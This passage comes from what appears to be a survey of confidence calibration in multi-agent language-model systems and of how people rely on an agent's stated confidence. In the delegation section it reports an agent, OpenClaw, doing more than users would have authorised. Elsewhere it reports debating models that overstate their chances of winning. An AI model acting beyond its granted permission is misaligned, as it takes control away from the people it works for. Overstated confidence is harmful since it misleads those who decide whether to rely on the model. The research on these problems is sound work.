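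Chu and Shen ran this task with two open-weight Qwen3.5 models, and the corrected rule gave the exact combined probability for all 32 possible patterns of readings. They scored the forecasts with logarithmic loss, a penalty that equals 0.693 if the answer is always 0.5. With the 75% inspection, multiplying without the correction scored 0.638, barely better than always answering 0.5, and the corrected rule scored 0.398. The prompt told the agents how reliable each reading was and which readings they shared, information that most agents lack.

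### Sending a probability instead of a choice

Agents that take turns can learn from each other's messages as well as let someone else combine them. In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026) ask whether such agents should send only the action they currently favour or a probability for each action.

They begin with a synthetic task for two agents, Alice and Bob. A hidden string of bits, each +1 or −1, determines the probability that the right answer is "yes". Alice sees the odd-numbered bits and Bob the even-numbered ones. With three bits, the formula could be

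```
P(yes) = 0.5 + 0.20·b₁ + 0.15·b₁b₂ + 0.10·b₁b₂b₃
```

The products simulate reasoning in which each new fact matters only in combination with earlier ones. The table shows what the agents would send in each version of the task if the bits were +1, −1 and +1.

| Speaker | Bit the speaker adds | Probability sent | Action sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | b₁ = +1 | 0.70 | yes |
| Bob | b₂ = −1 | 0.55 | yes |
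| Alice | b₃ = +1 | 0.45 | yes |

Bob can work out the first bit from the 0.70 and subtract 0.15. Alice can work out Bob's bit from the 0.55 and subtract another 0.10. The result favours "no", which is the better answer given all three bits. When the agents send only actions, Bob would send "yes" whichever value his bit had, so Alice never learns that bit and keeps sending "yes".

Shi and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of bits. Each probability message adds one bit until the agents have used them all, whereas action messages repeat the first bit forever if it has a larger weight than the second. The proof requires every combination of the bits used so far to produce a different number, so that the listener can recover the bits from the number.

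In this example, agents that send probabilities are right 72.5% of the time, compared with 70% for agents that send actions, which is a smaller gain than the proof might suggest. Agents that send actions choose the worse answer a quarter of the time, but only when the two answers are nearly equally likely. The probabilities also have to be exact, because the listener uses them to work out the evidence. Rounding to the nearest tenth could make 0.55 and 0.45 indistinguishable, and a listener that didn't know the formula couldn't work out the evidence from either number.

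Bias can do more damage than rounding. Suppose Alice sends 0.70 and Bob should reply with 0.55, but her message sways him and he sends 0.71. An honest Bob could send only 0.85 or 0.55, so Alice reads 0.71 as 0.85, the nearer of the two. She therefore infers the wrong value for Bob's bit and ends at 0.95 instead of 0.45.

An agent can be calibrated overall but miscalibrated after particular messages. For example, when Bob states 0.7, he could be right 70% of the time overall, but 90% of the time after one message from Alice and 50% after another. Shi and colleagues therefore use a stricter condition, conversation calibration, which requires each agent's probabilities to also match the frequencies among cases with the same previous message. To achieve it, they fit a recalibration formula that uses both the agent's number and the message before it.

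### Finding a way through half a maze

Shi and colleagues then had agents cooperate on six-by-six mazes. Each agent saw half the cells, and together they had to choose every move correctly. With small networks trained for the task, success rose over four rounds when the agents exchanged probabilities but not when they exchanged actions. Success fell sharply when the researchers made the probabilities overconfident and pulled them towards the previous message. Recalibration that used both messages restored nearly all of the lost success.

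Four general-purpose OpenAI models (GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini) gained little or nothing from stating probabilities instead of exchanging actions. GPT-4.1-mini solved slightly more mazes, while the other three solved about as many or fewer. With recalibrated probabilities, all four solved at least twice as many mazes as with raw ones.

Much of that improvement may have little to do with conveying uncertainty. The route ran from the top left to the bottom right, so the correct move was down or right 97% of the time. Fitting the recalibration formula to 100 solved mazes could have captured this pattern, and the agents exchanging actions had no solved mazes to draw on. Shi and colleagues tested this with a crude rule that replaced any forecast favouring up or left with an even split between down and right. This rule worked about as well as recalibration for GPT-5.4-nano,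 though recalibration did slightly better for GPT-5 after several rounds. The theorem and the trained networks are therefore clearer evidence for sharing probabilities over actions than the experiments with language models are.

Longer messages did not help either. When GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-nano passed on their full responses instead of probabilities, they solved almost no mazes, even though GPT-5.4-nano could solve more than 85% of them when it saw the whole map.

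### What a percentage leaves out

Sharing even exact probabilities sometimes doesn't help agents decide. In an example from Chu and Shen, one agent knows which of two types of connector a customer ordered, and another knows which type the warehouse delivered. Each type is equally likely, so both agents correctly state a 50% chance that the order matches the delivery, whatever they have seen. They learn nothing from exchanging those probabilities, so they have to tell each other which type they saw to settle the question.

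Like the connector types, most of the bits in Shi and colleagues' task matter only in combination. But Alice's first bit changes the probability on its own, so Bob can learn something from the number she sends. If that bit had zero weight, Alice would send 0.50 whatever her bits were, and Bob would learn nothing he could use in his reply.

Chu and Shen tested a harder version that also required the delivered product to meet capacity and temperature requirements. Combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases. Always answering "incompatible" would have been right about as often, because 46 of the 64 possible combinations of order and product are incompatible. Better calibration would not have helped, since the Qwen models had stated their probabilities exactly. When a fixed rule forwarded the specifications themselves to a model, the model got all 60 cases right.

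The engineer should therefore also ask each agent what it found. The agent that read the code may know that the repair needs a particular version of the login library, and the agent that read the logs may know which version the server runs. Knowing only one of these facts may not change an agent's estimate much.

Agents asked for facts must choose which ones to send. Chu and Shen gave one agent a manual listing whether each error code called for service, while another agent knew the code on the machine's display. Their messages could total at most 64 tokens. When the agent with the code asked first, the Qwen models answered all 100 cases correctly. When the agent with the manual had to send entries without knowing the code, a fixed rule that filled the available space produced 74 correct answers. When the models chose the entries themselves, they got only 66 and 69 right, because they sent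 about three and five entries on average when seven would fit. For manuals of up to 64 entries, writing the manual more compactly removed the advantage of asking first.

The agents also failed in simpler ways. Gemma-4-E4B, a small model from Google, left out the error code in 32 of 50 exchanges. The smaller Qwen model left it out less often, but this still led to 18 wrong answers. In 17 of those cases, the model that made the final decision gave a probability of 0 or 1, when without the code it should have given about 0.5. With a manual of 1,024 entries, the larger Qwen model received every entry but still got 3 of 25 cases wrong until Chu and Shen let it reason for longer.

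These tasks were artificial, but the difficulty also appears elsewhere. Chu and Shen cite HiddenBench, a test of 15 models in which groups with information scattered among their members reached 30.1% accuracy, compared with 80.7% for a single agent that had all of it.

### Two debaters who both expect to win

In a multi-agent debate, the agents exchange arguments over several rounds and may change their answers. For confidence to help the group, an agent's confidence should fall when it hears a good argument against its position. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) tested this with ten language models in 60 debates on policy questions. Each model argued an assigned side and privately stated its chance of winning after each of three speeches.

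| Debate | After the opening speech | After the closing speech |
|---|---|---|
| Between different models | 72.9% | 83.3% |
| Between two copies of one model | 64.1% | 75.2% |
| Two copies, told that each has a 50% chance | 50.0% | 57.1% |
| Two copies that see each other's numbers | 63.5% | 74.2% |

Exactly one side wins each debate, so the average debater wins half the time, however the debates are judged. The debaters' average confidence that they would win was 72.9% at the opening, about 23 points too high, and by the close it was about 33 points too high.

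In 61.7% of debates between different models, both sides ended more than 75% confident of winning. Prasad and Nguyen call this logically impossible, but that is a little too strong for a single debate. Each debater had just written a closing speech that the other hadn't seen, so two well-calibrated debaters could occasionally both believe they were ahead. They couldn't both believe this on average, and hearing the other side can't make both of them more likely to win.

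The last row of the table matters most for agents that share their confidence. Confidence rose almost as much when the models could see each other's numbers as when the numbers were private, even though a model that is 70% confident has a strong reason to doubt that figure when an identical opponent is also 70% confident.

A model with an assigned side may simply be playing the advocate, though, and agents that cooperate have no side to win for.

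### Does adding confidence improve a cooperative debate?

*Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (Lin and Hooi, 2025) tests a cooperative form of debate called ConfMAD. Two models answer a question independently and then discuss it for two rounds, attaching a recalibrated confidence score to every answer. At the end, the system takes the answer with the higher score. The table compares ConfMAD's accuracy with that of the same debate without scores, for GPT-4o-mini paired with Llama-3.1-70B or Phi-4. In these debates, the scores are based on the confidence the models stated themselves.

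| Benchmark | With Llama: no scores | With Llama: scores | With Phi-4: no scores | With Phi-4: scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIGGSM (arithmetic) | 62.1% | 65.5% | 69.3% | 73.0% |
| Big-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 73.0% | 76.7% | 73.8% | 78.1% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 78.3% | 83.1% | 80.5% | 83.4% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 69.3% | 72.5% | 75.5% | 78.4% |

The scores raised accuracy by 3.6 points on average. The comparison slightly favours ConfMAD, because the system without scores picked an answer at random whenever the two models still disagreed. But choosing the answer with the higher score added only about 0.7 points over choosing between the models' final answers at random. The rest of the gain came because those final answers were more often right after a debate with scores. The models also agreed more often. However, debate did not always help. Phi-4 working alone scored 76.0%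 on BIGGSM, higher than any of the debates.

The benefit did not appear in a later test on other tasks. In *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026) ran their own version of ConfMAD with pairs of smaller open models. On four of five tasks, including judging a writer's stance and detecting hate speech, it scored about 3 to 8 points below what the better model in the pair scored alone. On the fifth, MMLU, it scored about 4 points above. Debate without confidence scores came within one point of ConfMAD on every task, so the choice to debate mattered much more than the choice to share confidence.

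Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, explain why plain debate may achieve so little. They build on a mathematical model in which identical agents treat every answer they hear as one more vote for that answer. If each agent has a 60% chance of giving the right answer, then on average 60% of the votes it hears are also right, so its expected belief in the right answer stays at 60% however long the debate lasts. If the agents instead give more weight to confident answers, and right answers carry twice the weight of wrong ones on average, the evidence favours the right answer by three to one instead of three to two, and beliefs drift towards the truth. This works only if more confident answers are more often right. If agents are most confident when they are wrong, the same rule would make the group worse.

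Zhu and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, both to state their confidence and to use the confidence that other agents state. The reward combined a point for a correct answer with a logarithmic score for the stated confidence. Five copies of a model then debated for five rounds. Across six benchmarks and both models, the trained debate was 1 to 8 percentage points more accurate than ordinary debate. It was usually only one or two percentage points more accurate than a majority vote among five untrained copies without discussion. The largest gain over the vote was 6 percentage points, for Llama on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

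Training could help a model choose among answers even without confidence, so Zhu and colleagues trained another version with a reward for correct answers only. When both versions started from a deliberately varied set of answers, the one trained with confidence did better in 11 of 12 comparisons, by a median of about one point. Confidence therefore seems to help, but only a little. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from stating confidence better and how much from using it better, because the models learned both together.

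### When agreement is weak evidence

A group that has talked until everyone agrees looks reliable, and a group of models that agree without talking looks even more so. Both impressions can be wrong. Suppose five agents answer yes-or-no questions and each is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, a unanimous answer is almost certainly right. Now suppose that on one question in five, chosen at random, four of them simply adopt the first agent's answer:

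```
independent:            0.7⁵/(0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵) = 0.99
copying on 1 in 5:      (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.7⁵)/(0.2 + 0.8 × (0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵)) = 0.82
```

A little copying does so much damage because agents that copy always agree, while independent agents all agree on only 17% of questions. More than half of the unanimous answers therefore come from copying.

Models with similar training can make the same mistakes even without talking to each other. The three models that Kaddour and colleagues tested mostly made the same wrong predictions. A fourth model with similar training would have added little, however confident it was.

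In *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how well the share of votes for an answer works as a measure of the group's confidence in it. They compared groups that answered independently with groups that debated, passed messages along a chain, or communicated through a hub or a tree. When agents in a chain answered TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the vote share overstated how likely an answer was to be right, because agents had adopted each other's mistakes. But when agents solved school arithmetic problems independently, their wrong answers were scattered over many different numbers, so an answer with a modest share of the votes was right more often than that share suggested.

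The CAGE-CAL method estimates the group's chance of being right from who communicated with whom, which agents share a model family or a prompt, and which tend to fail on the same questions. It also compares the group after discussion with the same agents answering alone. The table gives averages over five benchmarks.

| Source of the group's confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Share of votes | 0.180 | 0.73 |
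| Share of votes, recalibrated | 0.082 | 0.73 |
| Best earlier method tested | 0.071 | 0.73 |
| CAGE-CAL | 0.056 | 0.84 |

Recalibrating the vote share can't separate real agreement from copied agreement. CAGE-CAL separates right answers from wrong ones better than recalibration does. It also worked nearly as well on a communication pattern left out of its training, with an AUROC of 0.82.

Comparing the group with agents answering alone contributed little of the method's advantage. A version that used only data from the group after discussion reached 0.81, and adding the comparison raised that by less than a point. The method also uses the content of the answers and the group's record on similar questions. Some of its advantage may therefore come from identifying hard questions, which would help a delegator but wouldn't correct for false consensus.

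Elahi and colleagues used a much simpler correction. Two agents answer, hear each other's reasoning and answer again. Each agent's second answer replaces its first only if its confidence has risen by more than a fitted amount. If the two remaining answers agree, the system adds their log odds, as in the engineer's first calculation, and multiplies the sum by a discount w:

```
combined confidence = sigmoid(w · (logit(c₁) + logit(c₂)))
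```

With w = 1, two agents that are each 0.70 confident have a combined confidence of 0.84, as if their evidence were independent. With w = 0.5, the combined confidence stays at 0.70, as if they had seen the same evidence. Elahi and colleagues fitted w to past results in 120 settings. It was below 1 in 118 of them and had a median of 0.65, which would give the same two agents a combined confidence of 0.75. The discount reduced ECE from 0.100 to 0.055 when confidence came from token probabilities, and from 0.112 to 0.063 when the models stated it themselves.

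The 0.65 discount corrects for both the evidence the agents share and a bias in how the system selects answers. The system keeps second answers whose confidence has risen, which favours those whose confidence rose by mistake, much as an auction favours bidders that overestimate themselves.

Combining the agents' confidence helped more with identifying which answers to trust than with improving the answers. When the system set aside its lowest-confidence answers, the rest were more accurate than those from the best single agent or from ordinary debate. On the full set of questions, its score was within about a point of the best single agent's on three tasks and 2 to 3 points higher on the other two.

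The engineer can fit her own discount if she has records of the same agents judging the same plans. She should collect each agent's estimate before the agents see one another's, since she can't recover the independent estimates afterwards. Without such records she could use 0.5, which gives the two agents together the weight of one. Their estimates of 0.55 and 0.10 would then combine to 0.27 instead of 0.12, still far below the 0.6 she needs to go ahead with the plan.

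## How do people respond to an agent's stated confidence?

Suppose an agent bids honestly on the authentication repair, stating a confidence of 0.65. The engineer's threshold is 0.6, so by the arithmetic she should accept, but whether she does depends on how she interprets the number.

A person's trust in an agent is an attitude, namely how well she expects it to do. Her reliance is what she does, such as handing it a job or using its finished patch. Reliance is appropriate if she relies on the agent when it is right and not when it is wrong. She over-relies when she accepts bad work and under-relies when she turns down good work. Trust and reliance can differ. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) gives the example of a worker who believes an agent is highly accurate but keeps a task because it is personally meaningful or the stakes are high.

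Even a perfect delegator will sometimes over-rely on an agent. Agent C states 0.8 confidence on five tasks and 0.2 on five others, and the engineer correctly accepts the first five and declines the rest. One of the accepted tasks fails, and one of the declined tasks would have succeeded. She has accepted a fifth of the tasks C would fail and declined a fifth of those it would complete, although each decision was right given C's stated confidence. A fair test of a confidence display therefore compares people who see it with people who don't, on how often each group accepts tasks that fail or declines tasks that would have succeeded, instead of expecting no such errors.

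### What people infer from an explanation

People often get an agent's answer and some reasoning, but no number for its confidence. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked 301 people to estimate the chance that a language model's answer was right. Each model's own confidence, measured from token probabilities that participants never saw, separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. The estimates of participants who read the models' ordinary explanations reached only 0.59 to 0.60, so the explanations left out information about errors that the token probabilities contained. These participants also generally overestimated how often the models were right.

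The overestimate would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. The models answered only 50% to 63% of the chosen questions correctly.

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied how sure the explanation sounded and how long it was. Participants' confidence in the answer rose as the wording went from "I am not sure" to "I am somewhat sure" to "I am sure". Longer explanations also raised their confidence but didn't help them spot errors. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the shortest had about nine, which stated only the answer and how sure the model was. Participants' average AUROC was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest.

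The researchers then kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's hidden confidence. In this subset, participants' estimates were better calibrated and distinguished right answers from wrong ones more accurately than with ordinary explanations. This was a simulation on existing data, so no participant worked with a model whose hedges were consistently informative.

Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, even in this subset. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful is of little use to someone who has no better alternative. A delegator often has one, because she can hire another agent or do the job herself.

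*Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models* reports a similar result for explanations. In its experiment with 308 people, explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the response included sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. This is a problem for the detailed bid recommended earlier, because its six sentences may persuade the engineer by their length. The space is better used for details she can check, such as the record of 40 repairs, than for more reasoning about why the patch should work.

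### Do hedges and percentages make people more careful?

In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people difficult yes-or-no medical questions and showed most participants answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers contained first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but...", participants agreed with the system less often and got more questions right than people who saw answers without hedges. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

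Kim and colleagues (2024) attached hedges to right and wrong answers at random, so the hedges didn't indicate which answers to doubt. They still reduced over-reliance, though they didn't eliminate it, probably by prompting people to think again or consult other sources. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found that people relied heavily on models' answers whether or not the wording expressed certainty.

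A percentage can make people more cautious about good advice too. In *Are You Really Sure?* (2024), people who saw the AI's confidence over-relied on it less but under-relied on it more than people who didn't. People who misjudged their own ability also relied on the AI wrongly more often, whether or not its confidence matched its correctness. The engineer has the same problem if she compares the 0.65 an agent honestly reports with an overestimate of her own chances.

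In a newer experiment, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested whether more detail about uncertainty helps. They gave 192 people eight medical questions with AI answers, four right and four wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information, a second saw one percentage for the whole answer, a third saw a diagram with a percentage for each reasoning step, and a fourth saw the answer with uncertain words shaded red.

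| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| The whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Each reasoning step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

No display made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Shading the words raised agreement overall, from 67% to 73%. People checked less when they saw the diagram of reasoning steps. They opened the answer's links on 32% of questions instead of 56%, and searched the web on 25% instead of 34%.

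Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram was clear enough for people to judge the answer without looking elsewhere. Since accuracy didn't rise, the diagram may only have felt like a substitute for checking. The shaded words may have reassured people because word probabilities mostly reflect phrasing, so a fluent false statement can contain hardly any red.

The experiment can't isolate the effect of detail, because each display used a different method of estimating uncertainty and a different kind of picture. The experiment also used the model's estimates without selecting for quality, and Villavicencio and colleagues note that such estimates are often overconfident. Overconfidence may explain why their percentages didn't help when Kim's hedges did, since a high percentage on a wrong answer can raise a reader's confidence, while a hedge can only lower it.

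### When the displayed number is wrong

In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) varied the confidence an AI displayed while keeping its accuracy at 70%. Participants decided whether a photo showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and then gave a final answer. The displayed confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

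Each group practised on ten photos before the 30 that counted. The 126 participants in the first experiment got no feedback during practice. In the second experiment, the researchers told another 126 participants whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, and gave them feedback on every practice photo. In the table, misuse means following wrong advice and disuse means rejecting correct advice.

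| Average displayed confidence | Adopted the AI's advice | Misuse rate | Disuse rate | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, no support | 40% | 30% | 83% | 6.5 points |
| 70%, no support | 57% | 28% | 73% | 11.9 points |
| 80%, no support | 70% | 41% | 73% | 7.2 points |
| 60%, warning and feedback | 45% | 32% | 80% | 7.0 points |
| 70%, warning and feedback | 59% | 29% | 73% | 12.5 points |
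| 80%, warning and feedback | 46% | 32% | 80% | 8.0 points |

People alone recognised about 65% of the photos. With the calibrated confidence display, they would reach about 77%, better than either people or the AI alone. Overstating or understating the AI's confidence by ten percentage points removed about two fifths of that benefit. Without support, only 26% of participants with the overconfident AI and 29% of those with the underconfident one recognised what was wrong.

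About three quarters of people who received a warning and feedback recognised that the AI was overconfident, but they still did no better. People who knew that the AI was overconfident followed less of its wrong advice, but also rejected more of its right advice. They also trusted its predictions less, although its accuracy was the same.

The wording of the warning may have contributed. Its example described an AI that claimed 90% confidence and was right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, when the real gap was ten. Someone who took 20 points off a displayed 80% would get 60%, which is below people's own success rate and a good reason to ignore the advice. This can't explain the underconfident group, whose adoption rate hardly changed even though their warning, also with a 20-point example, should have made them follow the AI more. A delegator who is told that an agent misstates its confidence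 needs to know by how much, and it would be simpler to show her the recalibrated number.

### Can people learn the correction themselves?

With enough feedback, people can learn to correct an agent's stated confidence. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people judge whether an AI was right from its displayed confidence alone. Participants believed they were watching the AI compare the numbers of coloured dots, but there were equal numbers of each colour, so looking at the dots didn't help. Each participant made 50 judgments and learned after each one whether it was correct.

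| AI's confidence | Correct judgments, first ten | Correct judgments, last ten |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a formula of the same form as Platt scaling, the recalibration formula from earlier:

```
logit(perceived chance) = b + w · logit(displayed confidence)
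```

Each result slightly changes b, the participant's general trust, and w, the weight they give to the displayed confidence. In the overconfident group, b fell from 0.62 to −1.9 and w rose from about 0.5 to about 2.8. The average participant would have read a displayed 60% as roughly a 70% chance of being right at the start and roughly 30% at the end. The true chance was about 1%, so participants had adjusted in the right direction, but their estimates were still too high. When confidence was reversed, 44% of participants failed to learn the pattern, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups.

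This experiment makes the skill look easier to learn than it would be with real agents. The simulated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.99 based on the published settings, far higher than Kaddour and colleagues measured for coding agents. Participants finished the whole experiment in about nine minutes, while an engineer may wait a week to find out whether a patch worked. Li, Yang and colleagues provided ten practice photos, and after that many trials people in this experiment had barely started to learn.

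Moore (2026) found in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that current models are overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. A correction that the engineer learns on easy repairs, like a fitted formula, can therefore mislead her on hard ones.

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) measures how quickly people revise their opinion of an AI and how far they carry that opinion from one kind of task to another. In the experiment, 240 people checked grammar, planned travel and answered questions about images, each time choosing whether to accept the AI's output or act on their own. Their choice depended mainly on how accurate they thought the AI was, and much less on their confidence in themselves.

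Those beliefs moved in the right direction, but about half as fast as they would under Bayes' rule. Suppose the engineer starts out believing that the agent has a 0.7 chance of success, as firmly as if she had seen it succeed in seven of ten jobs, and it then fails three times in a row. Under Bayes' rule, her estimate falls to 7/13, or 0.54, which is below her hiring threshold of 0.6. At half that speed, it falls only to 0.62, so she hires the agent again.

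Participants also carried their beliefs about the AI's accuracy from one task to the next. Those who ended one task rating the AI ten points more accurate started the next rating it three or four points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset as the rational benchmark, which seems too strict, since a model that does well at one kind of work is often good at others. But the carry-over is harmful when, for example, an agent is excellent at small fixes and poor at the database migration that follows.

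### Handing over a whole task

In all these experiments, people judged finished answers. When someone delegates a whole task, the agent also acts on her behalf before she sees any result. The evidence on delegation comes mostly from smaller studies of trust and oversight, so we still largely have to infer how the confidence an agent states in advance affects people's decisions about delegating.

In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 university students delegated five everyday tasks to OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent. Their dissatisfaction, which the paper calls "delegation regret", came from the agent doing more than they would have authorised, not from its errors. A stated 95% chance of success would not have warned them unless success included staying within their permission. A bid should therefore define success by what the agent is allowed to do as well as what it should achieve.

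Actions within a single system also differ in risk. *Delegating or Doing?* (2026) contrasts reading a record, which has few consequences, with deleting one, which is hard to undo. It also cites earlier research in which trust correlated with people's willingness to delegate more strongly than motivation, difficulty or risk did. If trust in an agent carries over from reading to deleting, people may let it do dangerous work because it has done harmless work well.

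Keeping a person in charge does not solve the problem if she can't tell when her checks are inadequate. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw agents at work. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but did not produce the evidence that would have exposed a silent defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. An agent that correctly names the most likely cause of failure in its bid might help people see which check is missing, whereas a general warning to check the work would not.

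Developers may depend most on an agent when they are least able to check its work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that developers tended to trust agents when working with unfamiliar libraries or languages. One developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident if their answers were similar. Similar answers are weak evidence of correctness when models make the same mistakes, as the models Kaddour and colleagues tested did.

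### Showing a record for each type of task

A delegator who sees how an agent has done on similar work may not need the agent's own opinion. Gu's March 2026 proposal, which also chooses a model by type of request, would show people the basis for that choice. The system first displays the type it has assigned to a request and lets the user correct it. It then shows a capability profile, which is the share of comparisons that a model won on this type of task, and a risk cue, which is the share that ended in a tie. If ties are common, the system may ask the user a clarifying question.

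Gu did not test the cues with users, so the paper doesn't show that anyone delegates better after seeing them. Gu also warns that high scores could cause over-reliance, and proposes displaying each model's limitations beside the scores.

A more basic difficulty is that the data come from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' replies to a single prompt and vote for the one they prefer. A win rate therefore measures voters' preferences rather than whether an agent completed the task. If two agents completed every database repair perfectly, voters would have no reason to prefer either and would call every comparison a tie. By Gu's formulas, both agents would then have a win rate of zero, and the task would carry the highest possible risk. Two agents that failed every repair could get the same scores.

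Gu says that the tie rate measures disagreement or ambiguity, not difficulty. But an engineer who sees "0.62" beside an agent's name is likely to compare it with her threshold of 0.6, and that comparison is meaningless for a win rate. The win rate would also change if the agent faced stronger opponents, even if its work stayed the same. The display would be safer if it showed counts of verified results, such as "26 of 40 similar repairs", and the standard used to judge them.

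### When is a warning worth showing?

An agent that hedges often may seem less capable than it is, and people may stop noticing its warnings. There is good evidence for the first concern. Kim and colleagues found that first-person hedges lowered people's confidence in the system. Zhou and colleagues found that the people whose preferences developers use in training are biased against text that expresses uncertainty, so training on those preferences may produce a model that hedges too little. The second concern is plausible, but these experiments were too short to test it. Participants saw eight answers in the study by Villavicencio and colleagues and 40 in the study by Steyvers and colleagues, rather than hundreds over several months.

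Silence has a cost as well, since people overestimated models that explained themselves without hedging. Which cost is larger depends on the stakes and on how well the warnings pick out bad work. Suppose a warning system makes the engineer turn down an extra share x of the jobs that would succeed and an extra share y of those that would fail. With a success rate p, a gain G and a loss L, her average profit per job changes by

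```
y(1 − p)L − xpG
```

so the warnings pay if

```
y/x > pG / ((1 − p)L)
```

For a routine job with p = 0.9 and equal stakes, the right-hand side is 9, so the share of failures that the warnings lead her to avoid must be more than nine times the share of successes she loses. Even agent C would fall short of this. If it warned her about its hard tasks and she declined them all, she would avoid four fifths of its failures and lose a fifth of its successes, a ratio of 4. The agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested are much worse than C at telling their successes from their failures.

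If a repair has a probability p = 0.65 of success, and the client would gain $400 from a good repair and lose $600 from a bad one, a warning is worthwhile if it is more than 1.24 times as likely to make her decline a bad repair as a good one. If a bad repair could wipe the customer database and cost $9,600, that ratio needs to exceed only 0.08, so almost any warning that makes her decline is worthwhile. In general, a warning that is equally likely to make her decline good and bad work is worthwhile only if p is below her threshold for accepting the job.

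For routine work, an agent can record its estimate for software to read and interrupt a person only when the recalibrated chance of success falls below her threshold. For expensive work, she should see the recalibrated chance every time, along with a specific check that could reveal the most likely failure. If she responds to a warning by checking the work instead of declining it, a false alarm only leads to an unnecessary check, so a warning can be worth showing even when most of the work it flags turns out to be good.

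## When should an agent ask a question, revise its estimate or hand the task back?

The engineer has accepted the bid that gave the authentication repair a 65% chance of success. The agent based that estimate on what it knew before it started. Once it opens the code, it may find that the request is ambiguous, that the work will cost twice as much, or that it can't do the job at all. It can then ask her a question, send a new estimate or withdraw. Each of these has a downside for her, so the agent shouldn't do any of them at the first sign of doubt.

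### What a question is worth

Suppose the request doesn't say whether the new 30-minute limit also applies to the mobile app. The agent thinks there is a 0.6 chance that it does and a 0.4 chance that it doesn't, and undoing the wrong choice would cost $50. If the agent goes with the likelier reading, its expected loss is 0.4 × $50 = $20. A reliable answer removes that loss, so the question is worth asking if it costs less than $20, including the engineer's time and the delay. In general:

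```
value of a question = expected loss if the agent acts now
                      − expected loss if it acts after the answer
ask if this value is greater than the cost of asking
```

The engineer's answer may also be wrong. If she answers from memory and is right 90% of the time, an expected loss of $5 remains, so the question is worth $15. If she is right only 60% of the time, the question is worth nothing, because her answer is no more reliable than the agent's guess.

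*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has a language model make this calculation during a conversation. The model assigns a probability to each thing the user might want and proposes a few multiple-choice or yes-no questions. For each question, it predicts the possible answers and how each would change those probabilities. It then asks the question whose value most exceeds the burden of asking it, or acts if no question is worth asking.

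They tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. One test mixed guessing animals with diagnosing diseases, and a correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal guess. With a penalty of 0.01 per question, the method scored 14.14, while the best rule that kept asking until confidence reached a fixed threshold scored 11.49. A single threshold can't suit both tasks, because the value of asking depends on how much a mistake would cost. At 0.6 confidence, the engineer's question is worth $20 if a mistake costs $50, but only 40 cents if a mistake costs $1.

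Someone has to put the cost of a question and the value of a good result on the same scale, even though Dong and colleagues describe the method as parameter-free. The method also depends on the model's own probabilities. If an agent assigns the more likely reading a probability of 0.9 when it should be 0.6, it will value the engineer's question at $5 and skip it if asking costs $10. Because the method looks only one question ahead, it can also miss two questions that are useful only together, such as which type of connector the customer ordered and which type the warehouse delivered.

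The REVOIR system, from *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), makes the same comparison by sampling several possible questions and actions, then weighing the best question against the best action. To check such choices, *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) sets up each task as an optimisation problem, so that a program can compute how much worse the agent's plan may be if a fact stays hidden. It also includes matched cases in which a good agent shouldn't ask, because the hidden fact makes no difference to the plan.

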